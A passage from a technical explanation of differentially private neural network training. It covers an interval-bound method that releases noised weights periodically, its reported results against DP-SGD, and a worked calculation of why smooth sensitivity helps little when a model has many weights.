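The second method, Abstract Gradient Sampling, makes the weights themselves private. It treats training as a regression problem whose output is the list of weights. AGT computes boxes for a number of training steps, and the algorithm then adds noise to the weights based on the sensitivity bound. The noisy weights are safe to release, so the boxes shrink back to a single point and training continues from there. This stops the intervals from growing throughout training, but each release adds to the total privacy loss.

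On MNIST and film reviews, Ghitu and Wicker report that this method significantly outperforms DP-SGD at small values of ε when both use the same batch size, learning rate and other settings. The comparison doesn't show that the method would beat DP-SGD with settings tuned for DP-SGD. They also acknowledge that their bounds apply to a more limited range of models.

The number of weights limits the benefit of smooth sensitivity here. For the version with δ = 0, β can be at most ε/(6p), where p is the number of weights. With ε = 1 and the small image classifier's 101,770 weights and biases, β is about 0.0000016. Even a dataset in which all 60,000 MNIST training images differ then has its local sensitivity discounted by only 9%, so smooth sensitivity is at most 9% below global sensitivity, however tight the weight bounds are.
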